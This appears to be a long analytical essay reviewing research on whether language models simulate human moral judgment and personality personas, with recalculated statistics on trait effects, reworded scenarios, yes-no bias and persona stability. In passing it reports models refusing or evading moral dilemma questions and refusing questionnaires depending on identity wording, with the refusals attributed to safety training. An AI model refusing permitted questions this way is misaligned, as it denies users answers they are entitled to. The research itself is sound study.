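GPT-4 is most like people in which good trait matters most. Of the four good traits, conscientiousness and integrity has the highest correlation with N in both, at 0.19 in people and 0.63 in GPT-4. Jiao and colleagues conclude that it has the greatest influence within good personality. Squaring these correlations shows that the trait and N share about 4 per cent of their variance in people and 40 per cent in GPT-4, which does not necessarily mean that the trait is ten times as important in the model.

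Most of that ratio comes from the design, because a correlation depends on how much the trait itself varies. People's scores for conscientiousness and integrity averaged 4.11 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so most of them saw themselves as fairly or very conscientious. The prompts specified only high or low levels of the trait. GPT-4's two groups scored 1.99 and 4.95 on the questionnaire, which makes a standard deviation of about 1.55 over the whole sample. Comparing such extreme groups inflates the correlation, making it a poor measure of how much the trait matters across an ordinary range of scores.

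GPT-4's conscientiousness scores vary more than people's, which raises their correlation with N. If people's scores varied as much, and each point still had the same effect on N, a standard correction gives a rough estimate that their correlation would rise from 0.19 to 0.39, or 15 per cent of the variance. Comparing the effect per point of the scale avoids this problem. N rises by about 0.09 for each point of conscientiousness in people and by 0.23 in GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore still exaggerates the trait's effect, by a factor of about two and a half, but much less than the uncorrected correlations suggest.

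Even this probably overstates the difference, because questionnaires measure people with some error, which weakens any correlation. The researchers knew exactly what level they had set in a prompt.

The effects of the evil traits also follow a similar order in GPT-4 and in people. Cruelty has the strongest correlation with N in both (−0.24 in people, −0.61 in GPT-4), and hypocrisy the weakest (−0.11 and −0.13). With only four traits, this similarity could partly be luck, but cruelty clearly changed GPT-4's judgments far more than hypocrisy did.

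### The persona that was not cruel

Oddly, a prompt that set cruelty low apparently made GPT-4 describe itself as more cruel on the questionnaire than it did with no persona. With no persona, it rated its cruelty at 1.03 out of 5, almost the lowest possible score. It gave 2.99 when the prompt set cruelty low and 4.93 when the prompt set it high. The same effect appeared for the other three evil traits, and in ERNIE.

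The prompt may have this effect because it names the trait. It has to mention cruelty to describe a character as low in it, and it also defines the trait as being cruel, ruthless and inhumane. Text that says a man is not cruel is often about someone whose cruelty is in question. If the topic affects a model more than the denial does, the model's score should rise, and this would be good evidence for word-level matching.

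Alternatively, the other traits in the prompt may influence how cruel the character is. Eight of the sixteen evil prompts set cruelty low, but seven of those eight set at least one of hypocrisy, slander and treachery high. A character who frames colleagues and betrays friends is hard to imagine as gentle, even when the prompt sets cruelty low.

The spread of the ratings helps to choose between these explanations. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.32, against 0.14 with no persona. If naming the trait were the whole cause, all eight prompts should raise the score by about the same amount, and the ratings should cluster around 3. Suppose instead that GPT-4 starts from 1.03 and adds the same number of points for each other evil trait in the prompt. The eight prompts contain 1.5 such traits on average, so each trait must add 1.31 points to give the average rating of 2.99. The predicted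 standard deviation is then 1.13, close to the reported 1.32. A persona with all three of the other traits would score 4.95, about the same as one that the prompt calls cruel. The same calculation also predicts roughly the right spread for slander (0.46 predicted, 0.55 reported) and treachery (0.49 and 0.51), but is somewhat less accurate for hypocrisy (0.81 and 0.98).

Spill-over therefore looks like the better explanation, although the model could also have given erratic answers to a confusing prompt. The results for tolerance also support spill-over. The Chinese prompt defines tolerance by asking whether the character tends to be petty, and a high level means that it does not. If mentioning a fault were enough to produce it, this definition should have made the tolerant personas less tolerant. GPT-4 instead scored 4.62 with high tolerance and 4.11 with no persona. This evidence is weaker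 because the prompt also called the character tolerant outright.

Part of the rise may be reasonable, because "low" does not mean "none". The people in the study, most of whom were presumably not very cruel, averaged 1.61 on cruelty. A persona low in cruelty could fairly score near that, but 2.99 is hard to justify. The score for the prompt that sets all four evil traits low would nearly settle which explanation is right, because it should be close to 1 under the spill-over explanation and close to 3 under the naming explanation. But Jiao and colleagues' tables give only its average with the other seven prompts.

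Vices raised the cruelty rating of personas described as not cruel, but virtues did not lower the rating of cruel ones. When the prompt said that a persona was cruel, its cruelty rating stayed at 4.93 with little variation, even though half of those personas were honest and half were loyal. GPT-4 seems to have filled in the missing or contradictory parts of a bad character from a general idea of what bad people are like, which fits concept-level matching well. Evil traits also go together in people, but less tightly, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.57 between cruelty and the other three traits.

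### One villain for four traits

Wubuli and colleagues (2026) tested this tendency more directly in *Ethics and Behavior*, in the comparison of people with GPT-4.1 mentioned earlier. They also tested DeepSeek, and their human sample came from China. I take their findings from Beautiful Minds, the newsletter of a psychologist who helped devise one of the questionnaires they used. The newsletter gives the direction of the results but no scores.

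The study used four "dark" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. It contrasted these with the "Light Triad" of humanism, faith in humanity and Kantianism (here, treating people as ends in themselves). Participants and language models answered dilemmas, and the researchers analysed the answers with the CNI model.

Norm sensitivity was lower in people with darker personalities and higher in people with lighter ones. Machiavellianism and sadism lowered it, and Kantianism raised it. People with more faith in humanity were also more willing to act. Dark and light prompts shifted the models' norm sensitivity in the same directions, but dark prompts reduced it almost to zero. All four dark traits produced practically the same pattern, and the light traits were similarly hard to tell apart. Giving the models descriptions of how the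 traits differ did not help. The researchers write that the models show "only a preliminary simulation capacity".

The newsletter's author says no real human being would produce the near-zero scores. This may be true of group averages, but individual people do score near zero. In Jiao and colleagues' sample, N averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.33. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one person in six falls below zero, though part of this is measurement error. The models fail to match people because every dark persona scored near zero, whereas only some people with dark traits would.

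The scoring may also hide differences between the traits. If Wubuli and colleagues estimated N as a probability, it could not go below zero, and a persona that broke norms on purpose would get the same score as one that ignored them. A sadist and a narcissist could then look identical because both scored zero. The negative scores in GPT-4's evil sample suggest that this could happen in practice.

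The four traits also don't separate as cleanly in people as the contrast suggests. *Associations of Aversive (‘dark’) Traits and Affiliative (‘light’) Traits with Moral-Dilemma Judgments* (2024), a study of human participants, also used the CNI model and found the same overall pattern for total dark and light scores. Among the individual traits, only sadism predicted moral judgments. It went with lower norm sensitivity and, surprisingly, with more attention to consequences. A simulation that gave Machiavellians and narcissists equal norm sensitivity would not be far from that result, but it would still miss what sets sadists apart. Outside hypothetical dilemmas, economist David Dickinson's research, described in Appalachian State University's *Research from economics faculty on personality types and moral choice*, links darker personality to more dishonesty and less prosocial behaviour in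 decision tasks.

Different prompts may explain why the two studies of models seem to disagree about whether a model can tell bad traits apart. Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4 all four of their evil traits together, some high and some low, which made the contrast hard to miss. A model told only that its character is a narcissist has to infer the character's other traits, and may make the character a complete villain. If so, the failure to tell bad traits apart comes partly from how models fill in missing details. A fuller description should reduce it, and so should a prompt that explicitly gives the narcissist some ordinary virtues.

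### Can a model play the part less broadly?

Models can also exaggerate personality traits. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, GPT-4 answered questionnaires as real people, based on their Big Five profiles. Its answers had better internal consistency than the people's own, meaning that answers to different questions about the same trait agreed more closely. High consistency is usually desirable in a test, but it is a fault in a portrayal of a person, because real extraverts say that they love parties and also that they like a quiet weekend.

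The exaggeration may be partly correctable. Hu, Garcia-Arch and Korn (2026), in *The Structure, Inflation, and Malleability In Large Language Models’ Representations*, studied how models represent people's judgments of their own and others' personalities. The models reproduced people's tendency towards self-enhancement but exaggerated it, and combining careful prompts with anchoring in real data brought it closer to the human level. This was a conference poster on self-image, so it is only weak evidence that the same remedy would work for moral judgment.

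A reader of the newsletter compared the dark personas to people who fake a disorder. Some personality tests, such as the MMPI, have scales to detect exaggerated symptoms. The comparison is apt because human role-players might exaggerate too.

The newsletter's author argues that the models have been trained on everything ever written about narcissism and still cannot simulate it, because a person's moral life comes from their particular history. He suggests that this may be impossible to fake. In a comment below the essay on Beautiful Minds, a reader replies that poor simulation by today's models does not show that personality cannot be simulated, just as the failure of a 1903 aeroplane to hover like a hummingbird did not show that only animals could fly. The reader adds that people become narcissists through years of social experience and learning, not by reading about narcissism, so a fair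 comparison would involve a system with lasting memory, long-term goals and a history of its own.

The commenter is right that a test of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek with short prompts cannot set a limit for every later system, and the essay gives no reason why a particular history should be impossible to compute. But the commenter gives no evidence that a system with memory and goals would do better, and admits that the experiment has barely begun. The two sides hardly disagree about persona prompting itself. The commenter also thinks that telling a current model to be a narcissist activates a cluster of meanings associated with narcissism, without the lasting motives that shape what a real narcissist notices, remembers and wants.

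## Do models follow the meaning of a moral case or its wording?

The HEXACO study suggests that models can tell "honest" from "not honest", but a list of traits is easy to read. A moral case is harder, because one word can turn a good deed into a bad one. Several groups have therefore tested models on edited cases, mostly without a persona in the prompt. Some edits change the meaning but keep nearly all the words, and a model that follows wording should change its answers too little in response. Other edits only reword the case, and such a model should change its answers too much.

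### Thirty deeds and their near copies

In 2023 Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model did so well because the scenarios resembled its training text. They rewrote 30 of the scenarios in a common form ("Person X …") and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. For example, Person X cuts off an elder's beard to shame him in the first version and to shave him in the second.

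The researchers recruited 400 American adults online and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. The models received the same instructions as the people, including a warning that strange wording was not an error, along with some example ratings. The researchers ran each query ten times.

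| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Correlation between own original and reworded ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

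People's ratings of the original scenarios correlate at 0.54 with people's ratings of the reworded ones, so a program that ignored the edits and repeated the old human averages would have scored 0.54. A correlation of 0.53 is therefore not evidence of partial understanding. Neither GPT model scored higher than this baseline. Llama and Centaur did slightly better, though with only 30 scenarios the difference could easily be chance.

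The pair about prisoners shows the problem most clearly. In the original, Person X works on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. The second version replaces "wrongfully" with "rightfully" and keeps the other ten words, so the campaign now frees guilty people. The average human rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, almost half the length of the scale. GPT-4o-mini's rating fell only from 3.86 to 3.81, so it rated the second version higher than people rated the original.

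People disagreed about the second campaign. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.93, perhaps because some of them think that prison sentences are too long, so −1.35 should not be treated as the correct answer. But the model's ratings still need explaining, because GPT-4o-mini treated the two campaigns as equally admirable, with hardly any variation over ten runs.

In eight of the 30 pairs, the edit changed the average human rating from good to bad or the reverse, but GPT-4o-mini's rating never changed in this way. The model did respond to some edits. Its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59 when traps for stray cats became traps for rats. It also rose by 1.35 points, slightly more than people's did, when Person X took a wounded combatant's hand, rather than breaking it, to gain information. Word associations could explain even these changes, since rat traps often appear in ordinary text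 without disapproval, while campaigns for the rightfully convicted seldom appear.

Some of the reworded scenarios are also silly. In one, which GPT-4o-mini rated −3.28, Person X closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. People rated 28 of the 30 reworded scenarios between −2 and 2, so the test mostly measures whether a model detects that an act has become trivial, pointless or doubtful. Only a few pairs, such as the one about prisoners, reverse a clear moral judgment.

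### Two opposite uses of "semantic"

Schröder and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a trained machine learning system can be expected to handle new inputs that resemble its training data. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, so they expect it to generalise to similar sequences, even though two similar sequences can have opposite meanings. They conclude that models generalise by textual rather than semantic similarity.

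In that sentence "semantic" means "according to meaning" and describes what models fail to do, whereas Li and colleagues use "semantic matching" for what models do in place of human judgment. The two conclusions therefore sound contradictory, although both papers are sceptical about simulated participants. The textual similarity described in the first paper is close to word-level matching. If it fully explained the models' answers, even "concept-level matching" would overstate what models do, because a model has to register that the prisoners are guilty before it can apply any stereotype of people who free the guilty.

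Models probably don't follow wording alone. Schröder and colleagues concede that larger models confuse a statement with its negation less often than earlier ones did. If models relied only on similarity between token sequences, the larger ones should still confuse "good" with "not good" just as often.

A narrower explanation is that the models memorised the original scenarios, which come from published studies and may have been in the training data. A model might then give a lightly edited copy the answer that fits the original. It would still be failing to read the case, but the problem would affect well-known texts more than moral text in general. The study cannot separate these explanations, because every reworded scenario had a published original. New pairs could separate them, such as the 80 in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), which differ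 only in a morally neutral word such as "with" or "without".

The rewording study's results may also not apply to newer models, since it tested older ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Larger models do tend to come closer to human moral preferences. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) compared 52 models and found this for proprietary models and for open ones with more than ten billion parameters. But all four models in the rewording study also matched people on the standard cases before the edits, so such a match doesn't show that a model follows a case's meaning. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers describe as the best of the four by general chatbot ratings, changed its ratings of the cases least. None of the four was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers, so the study doesn't show how such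 a model would rate the prisoners.

### The same question in other words

The opposite test keeps the case the same and changes the wording of the question. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A researcher could ask whether you should leave the call to help, or whether you should stay on the call rather than help. A consistent adviser who says yes to one question says no to the other, but in this example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the typical model answers no to both.

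*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) first compared 285 Americans with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. In the dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people. The second study, with 474 people, flipped the wording of the questions and found that the models leaned towards answering "no". The third, with 491 people, found the same leaning in everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. 404 Media reports that rewording the question in those dilemmas moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

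People therefore show a framing effect too, though a much smaller one. *A moral Turing test* describes how people also answer differently when a sacrifice becomes more personal. But pushing a man off a bridge is a different act from pulling a lever, so wording alone doesn't explain that shift.

GPT-4o did not lean towards "no", according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar leaning in other models, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, models gave between 31 and 203 per cent more answers equivalent to "no" when the options were yes and no instead of the neutral A and B.

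The fourth study by Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The chatbot version showed both biases, while the version without fine-tuning and Centaur did not. This suggests that the "no" is a habit of the default persona, and that models acquire it when companies train them to be cautious assistants, not from associations in ordinary text. Centaur did not lean towards "no" but still missed much of what the edits changed in the 30 moral scenarios, so these are separate faults, although they look alike.

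Every "yes" in the HEXACO study accepted a sacrifice, so these biases would lower acceptance under every persona. They could not create the gap between honest and dishonest personas unless the persona changed the bias.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that a question's wording had an even larger effect. GPT-4o said yes in 14 per cent of runs when asked "Should I pull the lever?" about the trolley problem, and in 99 per cent when asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. Most of the difference came from GPT-4o refusing or evading the first question, which Himmelreich attributes to safety training. The two questions are not quite equivalent, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do. But when Himmelreich kept "Should I …?" and described the case instead of naming it, GPT-4o said yes every time. In the footbridge case,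 where the rescuer has to push a man to his death, it never said yes under any of the four wordings.

The reasoning models o3 and o3-mini were steadier on the trolley case, answering yes 86 to 100 per cent of the time, but on the footbridge case o3-mini ranged from 2 to 71 per cent. GPT-4o's answers also changed over time. Its figure for the original trolley question had been 30 per cent nine days earlier, with the same prompt and model version.

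### A steady preference under unsteady answers

Most of these models have since been replaced, but the yes-no effect has not disappeared. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty dilemmas, in about 1.35 million trials. Huang asked both whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that a model favours the sacrifice when "yes" expresses that view, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

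stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias: b = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model favours the sacrifice in 30 per cent of its answers to "Do you approve?" and in 90 per cent of its answers to "Do you oppose?". Its stance is 0.2, slightly in favour of the sacrifice, and its bias is −0.6, a strong tendency to answer "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would think the model rejected the sacrifice, and one who asked only the second would think the model firmly supported it.

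Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91, meaning that it answered "no" about 95 per cent of the time when "yes" was printed first. Huang cautions that this estimate rests on incomplete data. Reversing the printed order showed that −0.70 of the bias came from the word itself and −0.21 from its position.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias by this measure (−0.08). But when Huang replaced yes and no with the labels A and B and balanced everything else, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, tending to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. Reasoning weakened many of these effects but did not remove them all. Every model setting showed at least one of them, so the problem persists in newer models, although "leaning towards no" no longer describes some of them.

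Huang also measured each model's view without a binary question, by having it rate both courses of action on numerical scales in 24 forms. The ratings ranked the dilemmas in much the same order across forms and agreed well with the decisions that models stated in their own words, with a median correlation of 0.87. The models therefore had fairly steady preferences despite their unsteady answers to binary questions.

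A simple formula relates the two:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the stance on the rating scales, from −1 to 1, m is the push from the wording, and s measures how gradually the answers move from one side to the other. With m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the wording alone moves an undecided model (θ = 0) from 18 to 82 per cent in favour. It moves a model that strongly favours the sacrifice (θ = 0.8) only from 92 to nearly 100 per cent. Wording therefore has the most influence when the model has little preference of its own, as one would also expect with people.

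The formula helps to interpret Oh and Demberg (2025), who drew a harsher conclusion in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They used Moral Machine cases, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. They first found a fault in earlier work on language models. Case 1 spared the larger group about three quarters of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favor saving more lives.

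After balancing the cases, Oh and Demberg gave four open models the same choices in 16 formats, which differed in details such as labels, order and punctuation. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6 per cent of the cases, and the other three did so for between 0 and 1.3 per cent. Oh and Demberg concluded that the models are not capable of moral reasoning in dilemmas.

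Agreement across all 16 formats is a strict standard. A model that gave its usual answer 88 per cent of the time, independently in each format, would meet it in only 13 per cent of cases. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, which lowers agreement further.

The results for single attributes are more informative. Oh and Demberg compared three formats at a time and counted a case as flipped unless all three answers agreed, so random answers would produce a flip in 75 per cent of cases. Llama 3.1 70B flipped in 70 per cent of cases when the groups differed only in gender, but in 16 per cent when the choice was between people and pets. Lacking a settled preference between saving men and saving women is hardly a failure of moral reasoning. However, reversing the labels flipped 54 per cent of the choices between people and pets, which is more worrying because the model otherwise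 had a clear preference there.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did measure the random variation. They gave 2,939 Reddit dilemmas to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which had to say who was at fault. With unchanged text, three runs failed to agree in 4 to 13 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. Small edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, which is mostly within that noise. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent.

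That pattern does not fit simple word matching, since replacing incidental words had little effect. But changing the point of view rewrites much more of the text and can also change its social meaning, because a narrator who defends himself gives a reader different evidence from a neutral report. Asking for the explanation first adds no evidence about the dilemma, so its effect is harder to justify. Four reasoning models still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the instructions varied.

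### The same verdict for different motives

A model may give the same verdict as people in every wording and still understand the case differently. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested this with a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague has been billing a health insurer for services never provided. The doctor either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate the doctor's character on 16 traits and the doctor's possible motives on 12 statements. Three statements covered each of four kinds of motive: duty, helping others, self-interest and hostility towards the colleague.

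The human ratings came from two published samples of 125 and 742 people. Five models rated the same stories, and their average character ratings for the four endings correlated with those of the smaller sample at 0.90 to 0.95. Each correlation rests on only four averages, so these high values are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. For example, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the doctor who stayed silent and the one who went to the newspaper almost the same.

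The table shows the change in average rating between staying silent and reporting the fraud, for the version of the story that the smaller human sample read.

| | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
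| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.38 | +0.49 | −0.20 | +0.26 |

People rated the character of the doctor who reported the fraud more highly, but they didn't think he was more eager to help others, and they rated him as more hostile. Every model rated him as more eager to help, and three of the five rated him as less hostile. DeepSeek-V3's ratings were within 0.11 points of people's on character but 1.75 points away on eagerness to help. A study that compared only verdicts, as the HEXACO study did, would miss such differences.

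People who saw the doctor as hostile judged his character more harshly, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. This evidence is less secure because the models gave many ratings at the very top of the scale, which can distort such comparisons.

Wu and Dreher also tried to match the models to the people by giving each simulated respondent an age, gender and student status drawn to resemble one of the two human samples, along with that sample's version of the story. In the first version, the doctor's conduct was recent news in the respondent's own team, while in the second the respondent had only heard about it some time later. The second human sample rated duty as a motive 0.34 points lower than the first. In the models, the difference was between −0.06 and 0.07 points. After each of three corrections for age, gender and student status, it was still smaller than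 the human difference, at no more than 0.17 points in either direction.

The demographic mix of the simulated respondents does not explain why the models barely reacted to the change in point of view. However, the descriptions did not mention personality or experience of hospitals, either of which might affect how a person regards a whistleblower. The comparison also cannot show that people reacted to the point of view, because the original researchers also recruited the two human samples differently.

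The models' generous reading of the doctor would fit a stereotype of the whistleblower as a selfless hero. This would be concept-level matching, since the short story contains almost nothing about his motives. Wu and Dreher list training data, later fine-tuning, the interpretation of the prompt and the use of the rating scale as possible contributors, but they cannot separate these with a single English-language story.

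## Does a persona stay the same when the prompt, situation or conversation changes?

Most of the models that changed their verdicts when a question was reworded had no assigned persona. Adding one could make verdicts less stable, because the wording of the persona description may also affect them. It could also make them more stable by giving the model something definite to keep to. Researchers have tested personas by rerunning the same prompt, rewording it, putting the character in a new situation, or continuing the conversation. A persona can pass one of these tests and fail another. Most of these studies score questionnaires, stories or quiz answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about moral judgment.

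### Fifty runs of the same prompt

The mildest test is to ask the same model the same questions several times with the same prompt. Only the random choice of tokens can then change the answers, and researchers usually report the standard deviation across runs.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, gave seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona of an adult with strong, moderate or hardly any symptoms of ADHD. In a fourth condition, the models had no persona. The researchers chose ADHD because it differs from the average character a model might slip towards. In each run, the model described a typical working day in the first person and rated itself on twelve items from a clinical questionnaire, for a total between 0 and 36. Three language models that had not seen the persona prompt then rated the description on the observer's version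 of the same items. Five psychologists also rated twenty of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the three models (an intraclass correlation of 0.95).

The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Persona | Self-report | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 29.0 (2.6) | 20.0 (2.7) |
| Moderate symptoms | 18.5 (4.0) | 15.6 (3.8) |
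| Hardly any symptoms | 1.2 (1.5) | 0.4 (1.9) |
| No persona | 14.7 (4.5) | 2.2 (1.8) |

These standard deviations cover 3,473 runs and include differences between models and between three versions of each prompt, so identical runs usually differed by even less. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports still closer agreement, with all fifty runs giving the same score for 30 per cent of its combinations of question and condition.

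This kind of repeatability is easy to get, because a model run without randomness would show it under any persona. A study's design can also increase it. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *PTCBENCH* that models have a reproducible personality under neutral conditions, but they accepted a score only if repeated runs agreed well, and otherwise ran the test again.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found much less agreement. It gave models the same personality tests repeatedly, and their scores varied more than people's do on retests. It concludes that a model's traits are shifting distributions rather than fixed quantities. Fleeson describes human traits as distributions too, so this alone is no objection to calling them traits. It would be an objection if the centre of a model's distribution moved for no good reason.

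### What 92 per cent of the variance means

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attribute 92.3 per cent of the variance in self-reports, and 89.5 per cent in observer ratings, to the assigned persona. Prompt design accounts for less than 1 per cent of either. These figures depend heavily on which personas the researchers compared, so they don't describe the models alone.

The calculation treats each score as a sum:

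score = overall average + persona effect + model effect + prompt effect + remainder

A statistical program estimates each term's variance and divides it by the total variance. Readers can roughly check the persona's share in self-reports by hand. The overall average score is 16.1. The squared distances of the four persona averages from it, weighted by the number of runs, average about 118. The squared standard deviations within personas average about 9.5. The persona's share is 118 / (118 + 9.5), or 93 per cent, which is close to the published figure.

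The variance between personas is as high as 118 because the strong and near-absent personas are almost 28 points apart on a 36-point scale. Variance is calculated from squared distances, so doubling the gap between two personas quadruples the variance between them. If the study had compared only the moderate persona with no persona, in equal numbers, the two averages would have been 3.8 points apart. The variance between them would have been 1.9², or 3.6, compared with 17.9 within them. The persona's share of the total variance would then have been 17 per cent, even with every model's answers unchanged.

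The wide gaps between personas also make every other factor's share of the variance smaller. The moderate persona averaged 21.1 when the prompt described the symptoms in prose, 19.3 when it paraphrased that description, and 15.1 when it set each symptom at 3 out of 7. This six-point spread accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance within that persona, but it is very small compared with the 28-point gap between personas. The calculation also includes only the effect that a prompt format has on all personas equally, and counts any other effect of format in the remainder. The numerical prompt, for example, lowered the moderate persona's score but raised that of the persona with strong symptoms. "Less than 1 per cent" therefore means that no format raised or lowered all the scores by much.

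The researchers' conclusion that personas are robust to wording is still fairly well supported. The numerical prompt differed slightly in meaning from the others because it described the symptoms as "mild" and the character as generally functional, and a human reader would also have inferred fewer symptoms from it. The prose prompt and its paraphrase, which gave the same information in different words and a different order, differed by only 1.8 points.

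### Near-synonyms and answer formats

Rewording tests try to change a prompt's wording without changing its meaning. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that paraphrases of "helpful assistant" changed models' answers less than real personas did. Each model gave a single answer, choosing the most likely token at each step, so chance had almost no effect. The largest gap was in GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about popular misconceptions, where the best persona scored 38.6 percentage points higher than the worst. Averaged over datasets, the gap between GPT-4's best and worst personas was only 4.6 points.

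On questionnaires about attitudes such as empathy and traditionalism, the paraphrases changed the scores significantly in 35 of 49 combinations of model and attitude, compared with 44 for the real personas. But statistically significant changes can be small, and the paraphrases' scores stayed close to those of the model with no persona.

Refusal rates were far less stable. GPT-4 refused to fill in the attitude questionnaires three times as often as a "homosexual person" as it did as a "gay person". Across all the datasets, Gemma 7B refused 28.7 per cent of the time as a "black person" and 3.0 per cent as an "african american person". No difference in meaning explains a ninefold gap, although the terms in each pair have different connotations and those in the second pair don't cover the same people. This is good evidence of word-level matching, but it concerns only whether the model adopts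 the persona at all, and the cause may be a safety habit of the default persona that particular words trigger.

Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion than Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues did. They gave five small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, about 5,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to mathematics. Each model answered as 41 personas (counting "a human" and no persona) in 48 settings, which combined four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three levels of randomness. They kept the persona and the questions fixed and measured three things: how far accuracy differed between two settings, how much a persona's rank among the others moved, and how many correct answers the settings had in common. The third measure is

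instability = 1 − (questions right in every setting) / (questions right in at least one)

For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy differed between two settings by only about 1 percentage point on average, but the third measure was 0.58, meaning that of the questions the model ever got right with a given persona, it got only 42 per cent right in all 48 settings. Rewording the question changed the answers more than rewording the persona did, and randomness had the least effect. Asking for an explanation was especially disruptive, as it was for the verdicts on Reddit dilemmas.

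Like agreement across Oh and Demberg's 16 formats, a right answer in all 48 settings is a very strict standard. A model with a 98 per cent chance of being right in each setting, independently of the others, would meet it only 38 per cent of the time. The best and worst personas also changed between settings, but many of the 41 differed only in traits such as race, religion or age, which should not affect mathematics. If the true differences between personas are close to zero, small chance variations will change their ranking. Instability also depended little on the kind of persona. The problem seems to lie mostly in how small models answer test questions, and scoring correct answers does not measure whether a model given a kind persona remains kind.

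*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study of personality scores, collected more than two million responses from 25 open models. It varied model size, persona and the use of reasoning, among other things, and found that the scores were persistently unstable. According to Papernotes' *PERSIST*, a summary of the conference version, reasoning made the models' answers more variable even as it made the models more confident in them. A model can reason about a test statement in many ways, which may lead to different ratings.

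### A divorce and a night at the bar

Situation tests are harder to interpret, because people change with their circumstances too. In PTCBENCH, Yu and colleagues kept the model and the questionnaire fixed and varied the circumstances across six places (a bar, a restaurant, a campus, home, a vehicle and work) and six life events (the birth of a child, divorce, a new relationship, marriage, graduation and job loss). The questionnaire has twelve statements for each Big Five trait, so each trait score runs from 12 to 60. Emotional stability is scored in reverse, as neuroticism. Most of the tests used the default persona.

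Places had moderate effects on most models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's openness and extraversion rose by up to 10 points, while GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness typically fell by about 2. Some events had much larger effects. During a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, equivalent to shifting every answer about neuroticism by almost one step on the five-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14 points, and its conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12.

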